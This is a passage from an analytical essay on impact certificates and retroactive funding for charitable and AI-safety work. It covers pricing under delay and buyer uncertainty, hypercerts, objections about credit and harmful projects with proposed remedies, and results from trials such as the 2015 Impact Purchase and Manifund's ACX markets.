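| 90% | $36,000 | $29,752 | $23,802 |
| 75% | $30,000 | $24,793 | $19,835 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $16,529 | $13,223 |
| 25% | $10,000 | $8,264 | $6,612 |
| 10% | $4,000 | $3,306 | $2,645 |

Without discounts, $20,000 is a fair price for the 40% stake if the tool has a 50% chance of success. With both discounts, the investor needs to believe the chance is about 76%. A founder with a 50% chance would have to sell about 60% of the certificate to raise $20,000, and one with a 25% chance couldn't raise that much even by selling all of it. If it took ten years to see whether the tool had helped, the 40% stake in a project with a 50% chance would be worth only about $7,700, even if a buyer were certain.

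Investors can reasonably doubt that a buyer will pay, even one that has set money aside. Optimism's *Retro Funding 2025* (2024) reported that important builders couldn't rely on the organization's rewards, because they didn't know how it would measure their impact or when the next round would be. One developer of programming tools complained that rewards were too rare and too unpredictable. In January 2026, Optimism paused the programme for at least 12 months, according to its *Season 9* (2026). It still had about 775 million OP tokens reserved for the programme, but said it might propose using some or all of them for something else.

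These discounts raise the price that a retroactive funder has to offer. Suppose projects cost $20,000 each and have a 10% chance of success. With ordinary grants, a funder spends an average of $200,000 per success. If investors have to wait two years and think a successful project has an 80% chance of being paid for, its certificate has to sell for $302,500, even if the founders sell their whole stake. If investors were certain of payment, $242,000 would be enough. That is no more expensive than the grants if the funder's own money also grows by 10% a year.

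The case for the market therefore depends on investors choosing better projects than the funder would. In this example, they would have to find projects with a 12.5% chance of success instead of 10% to make up for their doubts about the buyer. Investors who dislike risk, or who want to be paid for time spent looking for projects, would need projects with an even higher chance of success.

### How certificates differ from similar arrangements

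Retroactive funding doesn't require certificates or investors. In the simplest format that Scott Alexander describes in *Impact Markets*, a funder announces that it will pay for good things it likes, and anyone who does one may get money later. A borderline case is a founder who borrows rent money from a friend and promises the friend 40% of any later grant. The friend has the same financial incentives as an investor in an impact market but no claim to the credit, so this is a private deal alongside an ordinary retroactive grant.

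The sponsor of a prize usually announces a goal and an amount beforehand, then pays the winner. An impact certificate works almost the same way if the founder keeps all of it until a philanthropist buys it, particularly if the philanthropist announced the price in advance. Manifund's 2023 design was a prize, but it was also an impact market because other people could buy a stake before the judging.

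In a social impact bond, investors pay for a social programme, and a government or other payer repays them with a return if the programme meets an agreed target, such as reducing reoffending. The contract names the payer and the terms before the work starts, so the investors' main risk is that the programme fails. Suppose a retroactive funder signs a contract to buy the testing tool's certificate for $100,000 if 50 research groups use the tool within two years. For the investor, this is close to a social impact bond, but the certificate also transfers the credit, and its owner can resell it.

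In an advance market commitment, a sponsor promises to buy or subsidize a future product at a set price, as donors have done for vaccines. For example, a foundation could promise $500 each for 200 safety tests from whoever invents a cheaper testing method. If the foundation instead offered $100,000 for the method's impact certificate, the inventor could publish the method, sell no tests and still be paid for its effects.

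An impact certificate covers a defined piece of work, while a share in a company gives its owner a claim on the company's future profits and often a vote. Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Why certificates?*, compare buying a certificate to buying a car rather than a share of the car manufacturer. A founder could get much of the benefit of an impact market by setting up a company, selling 40% of it to an investor and later persuading a foundation to pay the company $100,000 for a free tool it had made. The law already covers how to divide that money. But the investor's return would also depend on everything else the company did, and the foundation wouldn't receive a certificate.

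Some things sold as certificates are closer to donations. In 2021 the health charity Noora Health auctioned a unique digital token, which the technology investor Paul Graham won with a bid worth $5.23 million. According to the EA Forum, the bidders were paying for possible future impact, whereas Christiano's certificates normally represent work already done.

Lightcone Commons' direct grantors resemble investors too, but they can get back no more than they put in. Unlike a profitable certificate, a successful grant therefore can't make up for their losses on other projects.

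### The case for an impact market

Supporters expect investors with good judgement to gain money and influence. Suppose certificates sell at prices that assume a 50% chance of success, with no discount for delay or for doubt about the buyer. One investor picks projects that succeed 60% of the time, and another picks ones that succeed 40% of the time. If both start with $20,000, spread it over many projects and reinvest everything, after five rounds the first will have about $50,000 on average and the second about $6,600. Unlike in regranting, no donor has to decide which of them deserves a bigger budget. But investors profit by predicting what the retroactive funder will like, which is the same as good judgement only if the funder judges well.

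Founders are supposed to earn more when they achieve more. The Hypercerts Foundation (2023), which develops a system for recording impact claims, expects this to attract talented people and encourage effort, though it warns that financial rewards can weaken people's other motives. It also expects evaluations to be more honest. Once a funder has made a grant, both sides want a favourable report, but a funder who hasn't yet paid wants to know the truth.

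Large funders would no longer have to choose projects in advance, which could save scarce grantmaking time if most projects fail and their owners never ask for money. However, setting a fair price afterwards is harder than recognizing a success. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* reports that Optimism's experience suggests people are good at judging which of two projects was more valuable but bad at judging how much more valuable. The review also found no data yet showing that retroactive funding leads to better outcomes.

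Waiting to fund a project is useful only if the funder learns more about its value in the meantime. A funder already knows roughly what a flight to a conference will achieve, so a grant is simpler. A new research method may fail or become a standard tool, and the funder could judge it much better after two years of use. Even when waiting would help, the Hypercerts Foundation advises against retroactive funding for projects that could do significant harm, because the market can't make anyone pay for the damage.

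### Hypercerts as a record of impact claims

Buyers need to know exactly what a certificate covers and whether someone has already sold it. David Dalrymple introduced hypercerts, a shared system for recording such claims, at the conference Funding the Commons in 2022. In the Hypercerts Foundation's 2023 design, each hypercert is a digital token with six fields. For the testing tool, they might look like this:

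| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contributors | The founder |
| Scope of work | Building the testing tool |
| Time of work | January to June 2027 |
| Scope of impact | All |
| Time of impact | From January 2027, with no end date |
| Rights of the owners | Public display of support |

None of these fields records how much good the tool has done. Evaluators publish their estimates separately and can disagree, so the record doesn't have to change when someone learns more. The founder can hold 60% of the hypercert and the investor 40%. After the retroactive funder buys both parts, it can retire them, which prevents further sales and shows that it is the final buyer.

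Owners can also split a hypercert. A group that protects trees could sell the effect on carbon dioxide to one funder and all the other benefits, such as protecting wildlife, to another. The group can't leave out negative effects when it splits the hypercert.

Two hypercerts must not cover the same work and impact, but anyone can create one, so overlaps will happen. For example, one might refer to a piece of software by name and another to the web address of its code. The designers planned search tools to help evaluators find such conflicts, but evaluators would still have to work out which claim was correct.

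The current version is less ambitious. In 2025 the developers moved hypercerts to the AT Protocol, the system behind the social network Bluesky, and made tokens optional, according to Hypercerts Foundation's *December 2025* (2025). Each hypercert is now a record of work to which other people can add measurements and evaluations. To prevent double counting, the developers plan to let owners turn each record into a token only once, but Hypercerts' *Core Data Model* lists this as not yet implemented.

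For now, hypercerts can document a project for a retroactive funder but can't serve as tradable certificates by themselves. In an example from Hypercerts' *Funding & Value Flow*, Alice plants 500 trees, and Carol funds her after reading an auditor's evaluation. Two years later, another evaluator finds the trees are doing well, and Grace funds the project retroactively. The record shows that Carol supported the project early, but she gets none of Grace's money.

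## Objections to impact certificates: buyers, credit and harm

In the earlier example, an investor puts $20,000 towards a free testing tool and hopes that a retroactive funder will buy its certificate for $100,000. Critics doubt that the funder will pay, disagree about what it should pay for, and fear that the hope of a payout will attract investors to dangerous projects.

### Why anyone would pay for finished work

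Once the tool exists, researchers can use it whether or not anyone buys the certificate. If the funder spends the $100,000 on new grants instead, the world gets both the tool and the new work. So a funder who only wants to do as much good as possible seems to have no reason to buy. Investors who expect this won't fund the tool's development.

Christiano's rule would solve the problem if funders adopted it and valued a certificate as much as doing the work themselves. But this objection is a reason for them not to adopt it.

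The usual reply is that the funder will want people to trust it in later rounds. Suppose it spends $100,000 on certificates every year, and the prospect of this money leads people to do work that it values at $130,000. The same amount in ordinary grants would produce work worth $100,000. If the funder refuses to pay once, it can make an extra $100,000 of grants, but investors stop trusting it and it loses the $30,000 advantage in every later round. If δ is the chance that each round is followed by another, the expected value of those lost advantages is $30,000 × δ ÷ (1 − δ). This is more than $100,000 when δ is above about 77%.

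A funder with a 90% chance of continuing each year easily passes this test. But if results take five years to appear and the rounds are five years apart, the chance of reaching the next round is only 59%, and reputation alone isn't enough reason to pay. A funder that has announced its last round has no future rounds to protect. Many foundations would keep an explicit promise anyway, but investors would be relying on their honesty.

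Reputation also works only if people can tell when a funder has broken its promise. A funder that promises to buy "good projects" can always say that a project wasn't good enough. In *Impact Markets*, Scott Alexander considers more specific promises. A fixed price, such as $1,000 for every life saved, is clear but suits only work with measurable results. A looser scale might offer $500,000 for an important insight into AI alignment and $100,000 for a minor one, but people could easily disagree about which insights are important. Funders could also go through a list of past grants and publish what they would have paid for each.

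Setting money aside makes a promise to pay more credible, but each investor's return then depends on how much the others invest. If investors put a total of $1 million into projects competing for a $1 million pot, they break even on average. If latecomers add another $9 million, investors get back an average of 10% of their money. The organizers can cap the total investment, but a fixed pot may still underpay if many projects do very well.

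Alexander preferred the buyer to be a foundation so large that it could buy every good enough project. In July 2022 the examples were Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, and the Future Fund collapsed four months later. A foundation that survives can still appoint a more cautious chief executive or lose interest in a topic. Even a buyer that has reserved money for the purpose can stop, as Optimism did in January 2026. Several independent buyers would help, though Alexander expected effective altruist funders to think so alike that their prices might look like collusion.

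Buyers also need to gain something from certificates that they wouldn't get from making grants. *Chaining Retroactive Funders* argues that a funder whose grants succeed one time in ten could buy certificates instead and avoid spending money on the nine failures, taking time to investigate them and risking bad publicity. But the funder would save little money, because the price of a successful certificate has to cover those failures.

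A guide to one of Alexander's funding rounds, *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs, ACX Grants 2024*, advises buyers to start from the grant they would have made beforehand and adjust it for the chance of success. If they would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of going well, they should pay $40,000 if it succeeds. On average, this costs as much as making the grants upfront, so buyers save money only if investors choose better projects than they would have chosen themselves.

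In Alexander's example, malaria projects cost $1 million each and a quarter succeed, so a foundation making grants spends $4 million per success. An investor who picks winners half the time spends $2 million per success. If the foundation buys the certificate for a successful project from the investor at any price between $2 million and $4 million, both are better off than without the market. If everyone already knows which projects are good, there is no such gain to share, and the foundation would do better to make the grants itself.

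Chen (2026) suggests in *What happened to impact markets?*, perhaps half in jest, that the final buyer will probably be God or an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable than people and shares their values. Such an AI might be very good at working out who had helped and could have plenty of money to reward them. But it has not promised to pay, and it would have no obvious need for investors to trust it in later rounds. Investors might also have to wait many years for their money, so few founders could raise enough this way to cover current expenses such as rent.

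### Total impact or the difference made

A reader of Chen's post objected that most of the work an impact market paid for would have happened anyway. *Will "impact certificates" value only impact?* illustrates the problem with two artists. One lives off a $10 million trust fund and will finish a painting whether or not anyone buys its certificate, while the other is broke and can't paint without the money. Even if the paintings are equally good, most people would expect the second certificate to sell for more, because its buyer helps get the painting made.

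A funder who rewards total impact would pay the same for a project that needed the money as for one that would have happened anyway. Suppose it buys the certificates of ten equally useful testing tools for $50,000 each, and six of the developers would have built theirs without any prospect of payment. It has spent $500,000 for four extra tools, or $125,000 per extra tool. If an ordinary grant could produce an extra tool for $100,000, certificates are the worse deal at any price above $40,000 each. But $40,000 might be too little to attract investors to the four tools that needed them.

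Paying only for the difference someone made would avoid this waste, but the funder would have to know what would have happened otherwise. Applicants would also have a reason to mislead the funder. The first artist, for example, would get more money by hiding the trust fund. People who care enough to work for nothing would get the least. Christiano's willingness to accept some windfalls seems reasonable for neglected work, but much less so for, say, a paper that a salaried academic was going to write anyway.

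Paying people for the difference they made also overpays when a project needed several people. Suppose an inventor, a programmer and an investor created a tool worth $90,000, and it wouldn't exist if any of them had been missing. Each of them made a difference of $90,000, so a funder who paid them all on that basis would spend $270,000.

A single certificate prevents this double counting, because its shares can't add up to more than 100%. The three contributors have to agree on how to divide $90,000, and an equal split seems natural. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, gives the same answer. It gives each contributor the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the three could have joined. Here only the last to join adds anything, and each is last in a third of the orders.

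The formula also pays people less if they are replaceable. If a second programmer could have done the job just as well, the inventor and the investor would get $37,500 each, and the programmer who did the work would get only $7,500. The second programmer would also get $7,500, despite doing nothing. Few teams would accept that, so contributors will probably bargain over their shares instead, as company founders do. Anyone they leave out can still issue a competing certificate.

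Buyers may also get less credit than they paid for. Alexander imagines a child in Kenya who works hard to build a water pump. A billionaire then buys the certificate and says, "I built that water pump". Many people would find this outrageous. Some kinds of credit can't be transferred at all. If a biologist invents a malaria drug and sells the certificate, Harvard won't hire the buyer to run its biology department.

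Alexander therefore considers letting founders sell only the credit for funding a project, or only a fixed share of all the credit, such as half. *Will “impact certificates” value only impact?* favours something close to the first option. It notes that earlier buyers had bought no more than 50% of a project's impact, and that if a researcher later won a prize for the work, few people would think the prize belonged to the certificate's owner. If funding accounts for 20% of a project's impact, a certificate for the funding alone should cost a fifth as much as one for the whole project, which might attract more buyers.

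This makes certificates more believable but less useful for investors. According to the post, someone who pays for a project beforehand deserves more credit than someone who pays afterwards, and someone who buys from the second person deserves even less. The price should therefore fall with each resale. An investor could then profit only if news of the project's success raised the price by more than the resale lowered it.

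Paying for total impact can also be expensive, even when nobody doubts who deserves the credit. Alexander calculates that if founders generally kept half of their certificates and sold them at the end, charitable projects would cost funders twice as much. If founders kept three quarters, projects would cost four times as much. One of Alexander's reviewers mentioned an excellent AI safety researcher on an ordinary six-figure salary whose work foundations might value at $10 million a year. An impact market could make foundations pay closer to $10 million for the same work.

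Higher rewards might attract more good researchers, but recipients would spend some of the money on luxuries. If founders instead sold their certificates for no more than the project cost, the first investors could buy shares in an obviously good project for $100 and resell them for $499, without contributing any judgement. Alexander's tentative compromise is for investors to compete by accepting a smaller stake. In a project that costs $1 million and produces $5 million of benefits, the winning investor might pay the $1 million for 21% of the certificate and later sell that stake for $1.05 million. The founder would keep the other 79% as credit but couldn't sell it. Alexander disliked this option too, partly because founders would have little reason to bargain hard for a share they couldn't sell.

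### Why harmful projects can look profitable

A certificate's value can't fall below zero. If a project does serious damage, its investors lose only what they paid, just as they would if it had achieved nothing. In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) argue that investors may therefore fund projects that everyone expects to do more harm than good.

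Suppose a project is equally likely to do $100,000 worth of good or $200,000 worth of harm.

| Outcome | Chance | Effect on the world | Payout on the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50% | +$100,000 | $100,000 |
| Harm | 50% | −$200,000 | $0 |
| Average | | −$50,000 | +$50,000 |

If the project costs $20,000 and investors buy the whole certificate for that amount, they make $30,000 on average while the world loses $50,000. A grantmaker with the same estimates would refuse to fund it. Investors could fund this project even if nobody is mistaken about its value, whereas in the unilateralist's curse a harmful project gets funded only if at least one funder mistakenly thinks it is good.

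Rare disasters make the mismatch much larger. In one of Alexander's examples, a $1 million project has a 75% chance of ridding Senegal of malaria, a benefit worth $5 million, and a 25% chance of side effects that do $100 million of damage. On average the project does more than $20 million of net harm, but investors expect to get back $3.75 million.

Careful buyers can't prevent this by themselves, because the price depends on the most generous buyer investors expect to find. Ofer gave the example of OpenAI, without claiming the company had been harmful. Even if everyone had expected it to do more harm than good when it started, its certificates could have been worth $100 million to investors who saw a 10% chance that some future funder would pay $1 billion for them.

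Chen replied under the post that ordinary start-ups create the same incentive, and that buyers of certificates at least want to do good. Another commenter compared the zero floor to limited liability, which means shareholders aren't responsible for a company's debts. Defenders of limited liability argue that without it, people would invest too little in new projects.

Cotton-Barratt answered that start-ups usually grow if their product is good and stop if it is bad, and that people they harm can sue. He was more worried about projects whose effects last even if nobody continues the work. Ofer's examples included a forum post with an insight that speeds up AI development, and a public list of the most dangerous virology experiments. It is hard to make much money from either today, but an impact market could change that. This seems to me a good answer to Chen for research that could spread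 dangerous information, but it is much weaker for a training course or software that its makers can withdraw.

### How far the remedies work

The proposed remedies either stop buyers from rewarding reckless projects or make investors pay for the damage. The next table compares their effects on the harmful project above and on a good one, which is equally likely to do $300,000 worth of good or $200,000 worth of harm. Each project costs $20,000. The figures show investors' average profits after subtracting that cost, ignoring any delay in payment.

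| Remedy | Harmful project | Good project |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$30,000 | +$130,000 |
| Buyers refuse projects with bad prospects and pay for the results of the rest | −$20,000 | +$130,000 |
| Buyers pay no more than a project's expected value at the start | −$20,000 | +$5,000 |
| A $60,000 deposit, which investors lose if the project does harm | $0 | +$100,000 |
| Insurance against all the harm, at a fair price | −$70,000 | +$30,000 |

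The most natural remedy is to judge a project by its prospects at the start. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt discuss a ceiling, under which a buyer pays for the project's results or its expected value at the start, whichever is lower. This removes the reward for reckless projects that happen to turn out well, but it also underpays good projects whose only risk is failure. A project with a 10% chance of doing $1 million of good, and no risk of harm, has an expected value of $100,000. Under the ceiling, its investors would get $100,000 one time in ten, or $10,000 on average. Buyers could avoid this by refusing only projects with bad prospects, as in the table's second row.

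Hindsight makes that gentler rule easier to get wrong. A buyer who sees that the harmful project succeeded may mistakenly decide that it always had a 70% chance of success, and so an expected value of +$10,000. The buyer would then pay the full $100,000 under the gentler rule, but only $10,000 with the ceiling. Founders can reduce hindsight bias by publishing a plan before they start, so that others can object and buyers can check what people thought at the time.

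Both rules also work only if nearly every buyer follows them. If investors see more than a 40% chance that a successful project will find a buyer who ignores its original prospects, the harmful project is still profitable. A policy of buying whatever impact one likes is easier to explain and likely to be more popular. The rules also require some of the work that retroactive funding was supposed to save, although Alexander thought spotting a possible disaster was probably easier than predicting a success.

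Screening puts the responsibility on whoever runs the market. Denis Drescher, whose team was building one, replied to Ofer and Cotton-Barratt that the team could delete certificates, hide new ones until someone had approved them, and shut down the site at any time. Drescher wanted to concentrate on work such as articles and papers, which have clear authors and an end date. A certificate for founding an organization would be riskier, since the organization could start with safe work and move on to something dangerous.

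This should stop obviously reckless projects. But Ofer doubted that anyone could reliably tell which attempts to prevent a catastrophe might cause one. Closing a market would also wipe out investments made in good faith. Drescher compared a screened market to a bazaar with enough security that thieves prefer to trade elsewhere. Ofer replied that there was no large market elsewhere for retroactive funding of such work, so the new one would create the opportunity. If it succeeded, less careful people might copy it.

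The people doing the screening can also have a conflict of interest. Someone who hopes to sell a certificate for having built the market gains if the market does well but loses little if it does harm. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt therefore wanted the work of building such markets funded only by ordinary grants made in advance. Drescher's team offered a narrower safeguard, saying it would never enter its own certificates in a contest it was judging.

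A commenter suggested making investors bear some of the damage by requiring everyone who seeks retroactive funding to put down a deposit, which the funder could destroy if the project turned out to be harmful. The organizers could start with small deposits and raise them until few harmful projects remained. In the example, a $60,000 deposit is just enough to remove the profit from the harmful project. Cotton-Barratt thought the idea was "hacky" but that this seemed okay, and that it would be easiest to apply with a single funder whom everyone knew in advance.

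Covering all the possible harm in the example would take a $200,000 deposit, which could stop good projects too. Investors would lose about $13,000 on average by backing the good project if certificates took two years to pay out, the deposit earned no interest, and their money could earn 10% a year elsewhere. Only people with a lot of spare money could take part.

Insurance ties up less money. The founder would have to buy a policy that paid for any harm the project did, and the insurer would study the risks and set the premium to match. For the harmful project, a fair premium is $100,000, half of the possible damage. This turns investors' average profit into a $70,000 loss, which equals the project's net cost to the world, including its $20,000 budget. The good project remains profitable. Of the remedies in the table, only insurance makes investors' profits match the projects' net value.

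But founders would have to buy the policy before starting, when many don't yet expect to sell a certificate. Someone the insurers trust would also have to decide afterwards how much harm each project had done, and for AI safety work that may be as hard as judging its benefits. Betting against harmful projects requires no policy, but it doesn't work because the harmful project's certificate is worth $50,000 to investors, so anyone who bets that it is worth less will lose money on average.

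No deposit or insurance company could cover the damage from a catastrophe that killed most people, and a financial penalty wouldn't affect investors who died in it. Chen's superintelligent buyer has a similar flaw. The buyer would exist only if AI had turned out well, so investors hoping to sell to it could ignore the risk that their project would help cause a disaster, unless they expected the buyer to judge projects by the outcomes that seemed likely at the start.

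Ofer and Cotton-Barratt thought in 2022 that launching impact markets would probably do more harm than good, though they weren't confident and supported more research on the idea. They were especially worried about markets funding work on catastrophic risks from technology, which includes much of AI safety. A market could exclude the riskiest AI projects and still accept conferences, courses and many software tools, but a grantmaker can often judge the value of those fairly well in advance.

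## Trials of impact certificates and retroactive funding

Most trials of impact certificates have involved low-risk work, such as blog posts, university classes and small pieces of software, so they provide little evidence about whether a market would fund harmful projects. They provide better evidence of how well investors choose projects, how reliably judges can price results and whether the promised buyers pay.

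### The Impact Purchase of 2015

The first trial had buyers but no investors. In *$10k of Experimental EA Funding*, Christiano and Grace (2015) offered to buy certificates for completed work, spending $1,000 in each of ten rounds. Applicants named the smallest sum they would accept to undo the good they had done. Christiano and Grace estimated each project's value and bought shares in the projects that offered the most value for the price. They used an auction in which sellers did best by naming their true minimum.

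Eight projects entered the first round. Christiano and Grace paid $600 for half of a blog post by Ben Kuhn on whether donation matching works. The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) explains how they estimated the post's value. They guessed that effective altruist and related groups moved $500,000 a year through matching, and that understanding matching fully would add about $6,000 a year. They credited the post with a thirtieth of that understanding and counted three years of benefits, which came to $600 in extra donations. The price they paid valued the whole post at $1,200, twice their estimate. This didn't matter much, because they used the estimates only to compare projects.

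They also bought 3% of Oliver Habryka's work organizing parties for the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction that has drawn many readers into effective altruism. They estimated $15 in extra donations for each of 1,300 guests, gave Habryka a quarter of the credit and rounded the result up to $5,000.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and a forum user called Larks joined as outside buyers in the third round. Cotton-Barratt later co-wrote the warning about harmful projects. The table compares what people paid for the same certificates.

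| Certificate | Buyer | Round | Share | Paid | Implied price of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn's post | Christiano and Grace | 1 | 50% | $600 | $1,200 |
| Kuhn's post | Cotton-Barratt | 3 | 33% | $400 | $1,200 |
| Habryka's parties | Christiano and Grace | 1 | 3% | $400 | $13,300 |
| Habryka's parties | Larks | 3 | 9.9% | $1,000 | $10,100 |
| Founding of EA Melbourne | Christiano and Grace | 2 | 1/70 | $1,000 | $70,000 |
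| Founding of EA Melbourne | Christiano and Grace | 3 | 1/70 | $1,700 | $119,000 |
| Founding of EA Melbourne | Cotton-Barratt | 3 | 0.4% | $200 | $50,000 |

Some of these were resales. Christiano and Grace sold their share of the parties to Larks for $100 less than they had paid, and sold part of Kuhn's post to Cotton-Barratt at cost. The prices for EA Melbourne, a local effective altruist group, differed by a factor of more than two within one round. According to The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase round 2*, the estimate behind these prices relied on a "vague intuitive feeling" that the formal group deserved 10% of the credit for the city's effective altruist community. Choosing 5% would have halved Christiano and Grace's $70,000 valuation, and choosing 20% would have doubled it.

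The organizers didn't try to value three of the first eight submissions because it was too hard to separate one person's teaching or translation project from other people's work, or to say what mentoring had achieved. In their report on the third round, they described how they valued a 90-minute computing class for 25 young children. They imagined ten such classes for every child in an American school year and compared the result with the country's research budget. Their estimate was about $5, which they advised readers not to take too seriously.

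The Impact Purchase (2015) had spent only half of its $10,000 by December. New applications rarely came in unless the project advertised, and the auction had taken up too much of everyone's time. For the final round, the project dropped the auction, asked sellers for one sentence and a price, and allowed haggling. It is unclear what the project bought with the remaining $5,000.

The Impact Purchase showed that people would sell credit for their work, and that at least two outsiders would buy it. Kuhn told readers to consider the post only half as good a deed as before. But almost all the work on sale was finished before the offer appeared, so the trial couldn't show whether the prospect of payment leads people to do more good.

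### The forecasting round of 2023

Scott Alexander and Manifold Markets ran a trial in 2023 that added investors. In Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants*, Alexander invited projects that would improve knowledge of the future. The organizers promised to spend at least $20,000 on the results, and the blog's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Update* reported that an anonymous donor had offered another $20,000. To avoid breaking American securities law, the organizers sold certificates only to accredited investors, meaning people with a net worth above $1 million or an income above $200,000.

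Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects in the spring, and the founders had about six months to work. Five judges, including Alexander and Chen, then valued each project, and the organizers offered to buy its certificate at the median valuation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*, the medians added up to $21,125, and only one project made money for its investors. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two others they especially liked, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

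The table shows four of the projects, with some figures worked out from the payouts.

| Project | Investors paid | Their share | Final value of the whole | Investors received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Morawski's classes on rationality and effective altruism | $300 | 100% | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC, a forecasting contest for students (largest investor only) | $3,306 | 66% | $9,200 | $6,072 |
| Manifolio, a tool that calculates how much to bet | $4,000 | 75% | $9,200 | $6,900 |
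| A study of how well people forecast long-run effects | $3,000 | Almost 100% | $2,000 | $2,000 |

A fifth project, Devansh Mehta's impact market for Indian journalism, was worth $1,000. The other 13 were worth $2,225 combined. One of them had raised $540, and its founder admitted that it had released none of the promised code, models, data or paper.

Investors as a group lost at least about 19% of the money they put in. They received at most $26,800, because the founders of OPTIC and Manifolio had kept shares worth $4,324. Benjamin Cosman's $300 investment in Morawski's classes returned 25 times its price, while all the other investments together returned at most 59 cents per dollar.

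Part of the loss was predictable. Alexander calculated that investors had paid prices valuing the projects at $45,000 in total, more than the organizers had offered to spend. Some investors may simply have wanted to support forecasting. The largest stake, $8,000 to subsidize betting on the prediction market Polymarket, also distorts the result. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, Chen pointed out that a relative of the founder had supplied $7,400 of it. Without that money, investors roughly broke even.

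Founders struggled to price their certificates. Morawski expected ten students and got 60, but he had sold the whole certificate for $300 and so had no claim to any of the $7,500. Alexander invited him to ask for some of his other expenses. The founder of the Base Rate Times, a site that presents forecasts in the style of a newspaper, set his price too high. He valued the site at $20,000, found no investors and built it with his own money. The judges later thought it was worth $6,000. With an ordinary grant, both founders could have asked for the cost of the work without guessing its value.

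### How the judges arrived at their figures

Retroactive funders are supposed to judge results rather than predict them, but many of the results hadn't appeared after six months. Alexander tried valuing Morawski's classes by assuming that they continued for three years and that 5% of the students became committed effective altruists. After discounting for those who would have joined anyway, he got a value of about $100,000. He didn't trust the figure, partly because the same reasoning would make education look far better than every other kind of grant. Most judges valued the classes at between $5,000 and $10,000. One reader found it close to parody that a panel of rationalists should rate rationality classes so highly before seeing what became of the students.

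Mehta's project divided the judges more. Four recommended fairly small sums, but Marcus Abramovitch recommended $50,000 because he thought it had perhaps a 5% to 10% chance of being worth more than $1 million. Chen thought this was far too much for some design mock-ups and supporting code. Taking the median removed the effect of Abramovitch's high figure, as it would for any project that only one judge values highly. Alexander felt they had let Mehta down by having to predict the outcome after all, and offered a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 if the project later succeeded.

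In his own notes, published as Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, Chen attributed almost all of the value to OPTIC, Manifolio and the Base Rate Times. Morawski's classes, which made by far the best return under the panel's valuations, weren't among them. Chen could imagine being persuaded to halve or double any of his valuations, though he was somewhat more confident in the ranking. An error of that size could easily turn a profit into a loss. If the organizers had paid half as much for Manifolio, its investors would have lost $550 instead of making $2,900.

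Chen spent much of his time checking whether people had delivered what they promised, rather than making the difficult comparisons he had expected, such as a popular blog post against a useful tool. He also noticed that he tended to value projects by what they had cost or how long they had taken, although a retroactive funder is meant to pay for results. Abramovitch tried to ignore costs and gave many projects nothing.

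Investors didn't seem good at spotting the winners, and Chen included himself. He had liked OPTIC from the start, but had doubted that Manifolio's developer would finish anything and had thought the Base Rate Times looked like a scam. He thought Alexander had done better when choosing the first ACX Grants directly, at least judging by the median grantee. But those grants were much larger, so they may have attracted more capable applicants or paid for more of the grantees' time. The median is also an odd measure if three projects account for nearly all the value, because a market could have a poor median and still find the best project.

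The results made Chen slightly more inclined to think that early-stage projects might do better with an organization that selects them carefully, as the start-up incubator Y Combinator does, than with an open market. However, he suspected that the rule on accredited investors had kept out many people with good judgement. He rated the trial 6 out of 10, and Alexander rated it 4.

A reader suggested that the judges publish their first impressions before anyone invested, which might have steered money away from Polymarket. Alexander replied that ACX Grants had received about 500 applications in its previous round, and that writing something about each would take longer than judging them the usual way. He hoped a real market would have many buyers, so investors wouldn't need to guess the tastes of one small panel.

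### Essay contests and monthly offers

Manifund ran several smaller trials around the same time. In 2023 it let entrants in Open Philanthropy's contest for essays about AI sell shares in any prize they might win. If a writer thought an essay had a 10% chance of winning the $50,000 first prize and an investor thought it had a 20% chance, the writer could sell the rights to that prize for $7,500 and both would expect to gain. But Manifund didn't arrange an official partnership in time, and few entrants and none of the winners used its site.

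A later contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk offered $6,000 for essays with bold predictions about China. According to Manifund, the certificates confused the writers and attracted no investors. The contest could have awarded the same prizes without certificates.

The Manifold Community Fund, which paid $16,000 to 12 projects between November 2023 and February 2024, tested whether more frequent payouts would help. The judges offered to buy each certificate every month, but no owner accepted until the end, because the offers covered only the work done so far and the owners also expected to be paid for future work. The judges gradually lost interest, and the last evaluations were a month late.

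Manifund also added an automated trader that was always willing to buy or sell, so investors didn't have to find one another. Prices stayed too high, perhaps because people could bet against a project only if they already owned part of it. The best projects in the fund had raised nothing from investors, which led Manifund to conclude that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

### The ACX Grants market of 2024

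The next market was meant to have several serious buyers. Alexander gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects in the 2024 round of ACX Grants and invited the rejected applicants to sell certificates. In *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, he explained that AI safety projects were more likely than others to end up on the market, because he found them hard to judge and often had conflicts of interest. The organizers would first remove any projects that risked serious harm.

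Five buyers agreed to take part: the next round of ACX Grants, SFF, the LTFF, the Animal Welfare Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. Manifund estimated that together they gave away between $5 million and $33 million a year. The organizers had particularly sought buyers from outside effective altruism in Manifold Markets' *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders*, but found only Alexander's own programme and SFF.

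The buyers agreed to treat a certificate like a grant application for a project that was certain to succeed, but they didn't set any money aside or commit to buying anything. Alexander warned on Astral Codex Ten that he might prefer new applicants and wouldn't buy a certificate he valued at less than half its starting price. Most projects suited only one or two of the five buyers.

This time anyone could invest, but they could spend their winnings only on other charitable projects. More than 50 projects were eventually on offer. Investors put about $50,000 into 12 of them, at a combined valuation of about $200,000. One was *Run a public online Turing Test with a variety of models*, which tests whether people can tell AI models from humans. It raised $1,999 by selling about half of its certificate.

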